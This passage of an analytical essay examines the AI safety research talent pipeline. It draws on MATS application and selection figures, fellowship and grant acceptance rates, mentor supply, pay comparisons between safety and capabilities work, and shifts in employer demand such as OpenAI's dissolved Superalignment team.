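The most detailed figures come from the mentoring programme MATS, whose *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, leaving 1,991. After a second round of automatic scoring, 804 went on to the stage where applicants choose particular mentors. The mentors showed interest in 519 of them, for example by inviting them to an interview or a work test, and put 189 on their ranked lists. MATS offered places to 126 of these, or 5.7% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

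This analysis is unsigned and isn't on MATS's main website. A companion page, MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, says that 1,059 people reached the mentor stage, not 804. But the number of offers is consistent with the 120 places announced in MATS's *Summer 2026*.

Competition for places at MATS has grown. The program accepted about a third of applicants in summer 2022, the first time it opened applications to everyone. In summer 2025 it received 1,454 completed applications, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, and had 98 fellows, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. A year later applications had risen by about half and places by about a fifth.

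Research funders have also received far more applications than they accepted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set up the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund alignment research. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60. It had earlier received more than 300 applications for grants to protect infrastructure and public services from AI-related risks, and awarded 20, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications for 14 doctoral fellowships, 35% more than in 2025.

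| Programme | Applications | Offers or awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship, 2026 | 240 | 14 | 5.8% |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 60 | Under 7.5% |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Over 300 | 20 | Under 6.7% |

MATS and the Cooperative AI Foundation each had about 17 applicants per place, although MATS offers mentors from the best-known laboratories and the foundation is far less famous. This doesn't fit the Matthew effect, which predicts that applicants will crowd into famous groups.

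Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in safety research that more than 200 people have completed or joined since early 2025. Its page for applicants doesn't give the number who applied, so there is no acceptance rate to compare with the others.

### How many good applicants miss out

An acceptance rate of 6% does not mean that 94% of applicants were good enough and missed out, partly because the same person can apply to several programmes. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five programmes, and each programme has 100 places. Every programme accepts 10% of its applicants, but half of the people get a place if nobody is accepted twice. Pranjal Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), describes months of reading through project after project and applying, mostly without success. An applicant like this is counted in several programmes' totals.

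Many applicants may also be unsuitable. In 2026, MATS deliberately sought more first-stage applicants than it needed, so some of the increase in applications reflects its own publicity. Chatbots have also made application forms easier to fill in. MATS checked applications for AI-written text, and those containing more of it tended to do worse.

The waiting list is a better guide to how many good people missed out. Cohort size limits offers but not rankings, so MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* treats a place on a mentor's list as the clearest sign that the process picked someone. By that standard, 63 suitable people did not get an offer, half as many as the 126 who did. Some of the 63 may have got in later, since only 108 people had accepted their offers. But a mentor with room for one fellow has little reason to rank ten, so the lists probably leave out people the mentors would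 have been happy to supervise. If everyone a mentor showed interest in was suitable, 393 suitable people did not get an offer. The true number is probably between 63 and 393, which is a lot for a field with about 600 full-time technical staff in 2025, but far short of 2,000.

MATS is also not very good at predicting which applicants will do well. MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts tested. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings. MATS therefore probably rejected some people who would have done as well as some it accepted. But only accepted applicants have ratings, and they are more alike than the whole pool, so applications look less informative than they are. Applications may still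 separate strong candidates from very weak ones.

Some evidence suggests that there is no large reserve of excellent candidates. Across four cohorts, the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, even though completed applications ranged from 878 to 1,454. The analysis concludes that the applicant pool limits quality more than the scoring method does. However, mentors may grade each cohort relative to the last, which would keep the average nearly constant even if quality changed.

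People who know the programme disagree about whether its fellows are getting better. In one online discussion, a critic said that the typical fellow had become less useful to the field with each recent cohort, and that half could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival. Someone who helps run the programme replied that the claim about half the fellows was wrong and that technical ability had risen steadily. They disagreed partly about what counts as qualified. The critic wanted people who care about the danger and think about strategy, while most mentors want people who can run machine learning experiments. The critic also pointed out that the acceptance rate would fall if more people were learning to look like good candidates.

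The evidence on research grants is weaker. One reader who replied to Transformer claimed, without giving a source, that AISI could fund only half the Alignment Project proposals it wanted to. The reader was describing the fund when it had £15 million. It later grew to £27 million, which may have covered many of the remaining proposals.

These figures show that the programmes can fill the places they have. Recruiting more enthusiasts would not have added any fellows to the summer cohort, which counts against the argument from motives as an explanation of why the field isn't bigger. The figures don't show that safety is as popular as capabilities research. A capabilities internship at a leading laboratory might have 50 applicants per place, in which case safety would be less attractive even with 17.

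### Experience and supervision

Beginners and experienced researchers face different job markets. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, has written that training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with "a scarce group of mentors". He wrote this when MATS was still accepting about 15% of applicants. This plausibly explains why a field can turn beginners away and still be short of people. A new fellow needs someone to suggest a problem, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and say when to give up, and few people have worked on safety long enough to do that well.

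MATS's numbers only partly support him. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors and 57 served. The programme later said it had accepted 27% of would-be mentors for the following winter. These figures don't suggest a shortage of people willing to supervise. MATS may have rejected many of them because it doubted their experience or their research plans, in which case good mentors are still scarce. It also had 1.7 fellows per mentor in summer 2025 and planned for 1.2 a year later. If supervision were the only limit, one would expect each mentor to take on more people. Money and space probably matter too, because MATS pays for its fellows' housing and computing as well as their stipends.

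Applicants also need a research record to get the training that would give them one. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Kidd, says that MATS in practice requires some tangible research output. Anthropic, by contrast, tells fellowship applicants that they don't need a doctorate, published papers or earlier machine learning experience. Applicants without a record will still compete against people who have one.

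Most people who get trained find work in the field. MATS says that 75% of people who took part before 2026 now work in it, and the announcement *Astra fellowship* gives 80% for the first cohort of a similar programme in Berkeley. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows joined the company full-time. If that rate holds for all 200 fellows, at least 70 have joined, compared with the 119 safety staff Glass.ai counted there in early 2026.

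Organisations that publish these figures have an interest in making them look good, and they pick people who might have found such jobs anyway. Even so, figures this high would be hard to explain if there were a surplus of trained safety researchers. The main bottleneck seems to be getting from wanting to do the work to being able to do it unsupervised.

### Pay for safety and capabilities work

The public-good argument holds only if researchers give something up by doing safety work. The fairest way to test this is to compare safety and capabilities researchers at the same company and career stage.

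Anthropic's fellowship offers an approximate comparison of pay for safety and capabilities work. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) describes a programme that covers safety, security, policy and reinforcement learning, which is one of the main methods companies use to make models more capable. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that each fellow receives that amount, or a little over $65,000 for four months. A fellow therefore earns no less by choosing safety over reinforcement learning. The comparison is limited because the post is temporary and some fellows in the reinforcement learning group may be working on safety problems.

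The same may be true of permanent staff. Amodei said in a 2025 podcast interview that Anthropic assigns each recruit to a level and doesn't negotiate over it. If the level sets the pay, interpretability and capabilities researchers at the same level should earn about the same. But a company may promote people faster when their work leads directly to a product, and that difference wouldn't show up in a comparison of advertised salaries.

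Pay differs much more between types of employer. The Astra fellowship, run by the non-profit Constellation, offers about $8,000 a month, or roughly $1,850 a week. MATS offers $19,200 for its winter 2027 programme, plus free housing and meals. That stipend comes to $1,920 a week if the programme lasts ten weeks, as it did in summer 2025. Both programmes pay about half Anthropic's rate. A doctoral student on the $35,000 stipend used in the earlier cost calculation gets about $670 a week, so a student who left for any of these programmes would earn more while it lasted.

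Researchers who move from a university to a safety fellowship therefore earn more, while those who leave a company for a non-profit usually earn less. Capabilities researchers making the same moves would see the same changes, so these comparisons are weak evidence that the research subject affects pay. Safety researchers may take pay cuts more often simply because non-profits do so much of the specialist work. Short contracts add financial insecurity. Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months and Astra lasts five, and neither promises a job at the end. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), lasts under five months and gives its fellows no access to the company's internal systems. A software engineer with a mortgage might turn down all three without having any objection to safety research.

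Discussions of the subject often cite the enormous offers that companies made to a few capabilities researchers in 2025. Sam Altman said that June that Meta had offered some of his staff at OpenAI signing bonuses of $100 million, and The New York Times later reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Altman had some reason to make Meta's offers sound excessive, because Meta was trying to hire his employees. Offers like these are extreme cases, meant for a handful of people a company thought could put it ahead of its competitors, and a typical doctoral student was very unlikely to get one. They could still affect choices if students overestimate their chances, or if safety teams lose their few senior people to rivals with that much to spend.

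### Is interpretability good training for other jobs?

One participant in an online discussion was "quite confident" that a significant fraction of newcomers choose mechanistic interpretability because it also prepares them for well-paid work as ordinary machine learning engineers. On this view, somebody who spends two years studying how language models work internally can get a job building them if a career in safety doesn't work out. Somebody who spent that time on the mathematics of ideal agents would have more trouble doing so.

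This is one participant's opinion, given without figures. Another participant asked why the reverse couldn't be true, with people who already enjoy machine learning engineering choosing alignment work that uses it. Under either explanation, the same people would end up in the same projects. The first participant also suggested that companies like to sponsor junior interpretability researchers because some may later move to commercial work. Someone else thought it unlikely that anybody at Google DeepMind hired for that reason.

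MATS's figures loosely fit the idea that people prefer safety training that could also lead to an ordinary engineering job. In summer 2026, 1,683 applicants (76%) chose the empirical track, where people run experiments on models, and 687 chose theory. Applicants could choose more than one track, and 107 of the offers were for the empirical track, so they may just have applied where there were more places. But if most people wanted the training only as a route to an ordinary engineering job, three quarters of MATS's past participants probably wouldn't still be in the field. Perhaps they like having the option but haven't needed it.

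If the claim is right, high pay in capabilities research brings recruits to interpretability, because that pay makes the insurance valuable. This reverses one of the usual explanations, that high pay draws people away from interpretability.

### The cost of changing topic

Established researchers have more to lose by changing direction than the early-career people discussed so far, and the best estimate of how much comes from biomedicine. In "The Elasticity of Science" (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health set aside grants for particular topics. Scientists whose earlier work was close to the topic could apply without changing much, while others would have had to move further from what they knew. Myers estimated the price of a change in direction by comparing how far applicants were willing to move with how much money was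 on offer.

One study found that getting a scientist to work on even slightly different topics takes substantial expected funding, meaning the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. But targeted grants also seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

This causal estimate is better evidence than interviews, but the amounts may not apply to machine learning. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, new animals and staff with different training. A machine learning researcher can often keep the same programming tools and chips, which should make switching cheaper. But a biologist's main alternative is usually another grant, while a machine learning researcher may have to turn down a company's salary to take one. Myers also studied moves within biomedicine, mostly by people who already ran laboratories, so his results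 are weak evidence about students who haven't yet settled on a subject.

The Alignment Project shows roughly what happens when a funder offers such money for alignment. More than 800 teams applied. If all £27 million went to the first 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, and the average application would have an expected value of less than £34,000. Some of the winners had to change their research only a little, which may help explain why so small an expected sum attracted so many teams. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists known for their work on how rules and information shape people's behaviour, will apply the same theory to AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli will test a training method that Silverstein had already helped to develop. They want to see whether it makes models easier to predict, and also whether it makes them train faster and perform better,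 an aim that is hard to distinguish from capabilities research.

Beginners seem much more flexible. Of the 108 people who had accepted a place at MATS, 40 got their first choice of research group and 24 accepted one they had ranked fourth or lower. Many evidently cared more about having a safety problem to work on than about which one it was. A funder that wants more safety researchers can therefore probably get more for its money by funding students than by funding professors, although students need professors or similar people to supervise them.

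### When employers change their minds

The number of places can also change suddenly because of a company's decision, regardless of what researchers want to work on. In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024, both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

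Leike gave this account to explain why he had just resigned, so it is not neutral. But he went to Anthropic to continue the same kind of research, and its advertisement for fellows now includes his recommendation. This suggests that a team can disappear even when the people who built it still want to do the work.

Public funding can be just as unpredictable. When AISI announced the 60 grants in February 2026, it said that applications for another round would open that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. More than 700 unsuccessful applicants who might have reapplied will have to look for other funding.

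Employers can also move people in the other direction. In August 2026 Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, without needing any new applicants. That was more people than all the safety staff Glass.ai had found at the company earlier in the year. Most of this work probably falls outside safety research as defined here, since keeping intruders out of a company's computers or a service running is ordinary engineering. The move also does not show what the engineers wanted to work on. It does show that a large company can quickly find people for work it considers urgent, and that the division of labour inside a laboratory need not reflect its employees' preferences.

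Companies may eventually need fewer people for some of this work. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that carry out alignment research. If such agents become reliable, a laboratory could get more alignment research by buying computing power, and the number of willing people would matter less. The agents would probably first replace people in the jobs most beginners apply for, which involve running experiments to answer a clear question. The same person who defended MATS's recent fellows expects AI to replace or supplement people who do this work and thinks mentors may start to value strategic knowledge more.

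Demand for experienced researchers might well rise, because somebody has to choose the research questions and check the results. Checking is especially hard in alignment, where it may be difficult to notice that an agent's result looks good but is wrong. A company that uses AI to decide whether AI is safe also needs people who can tell when the AI has made a mistake. This could worsen the shortage of experienced people, since researchers have traditionally acquired that judgement by doing beginners' work first. For now, Anthropic is still recruiting beginners. It has widened the range of research its fellows can join and is taking applications for a cohort that starts in January.
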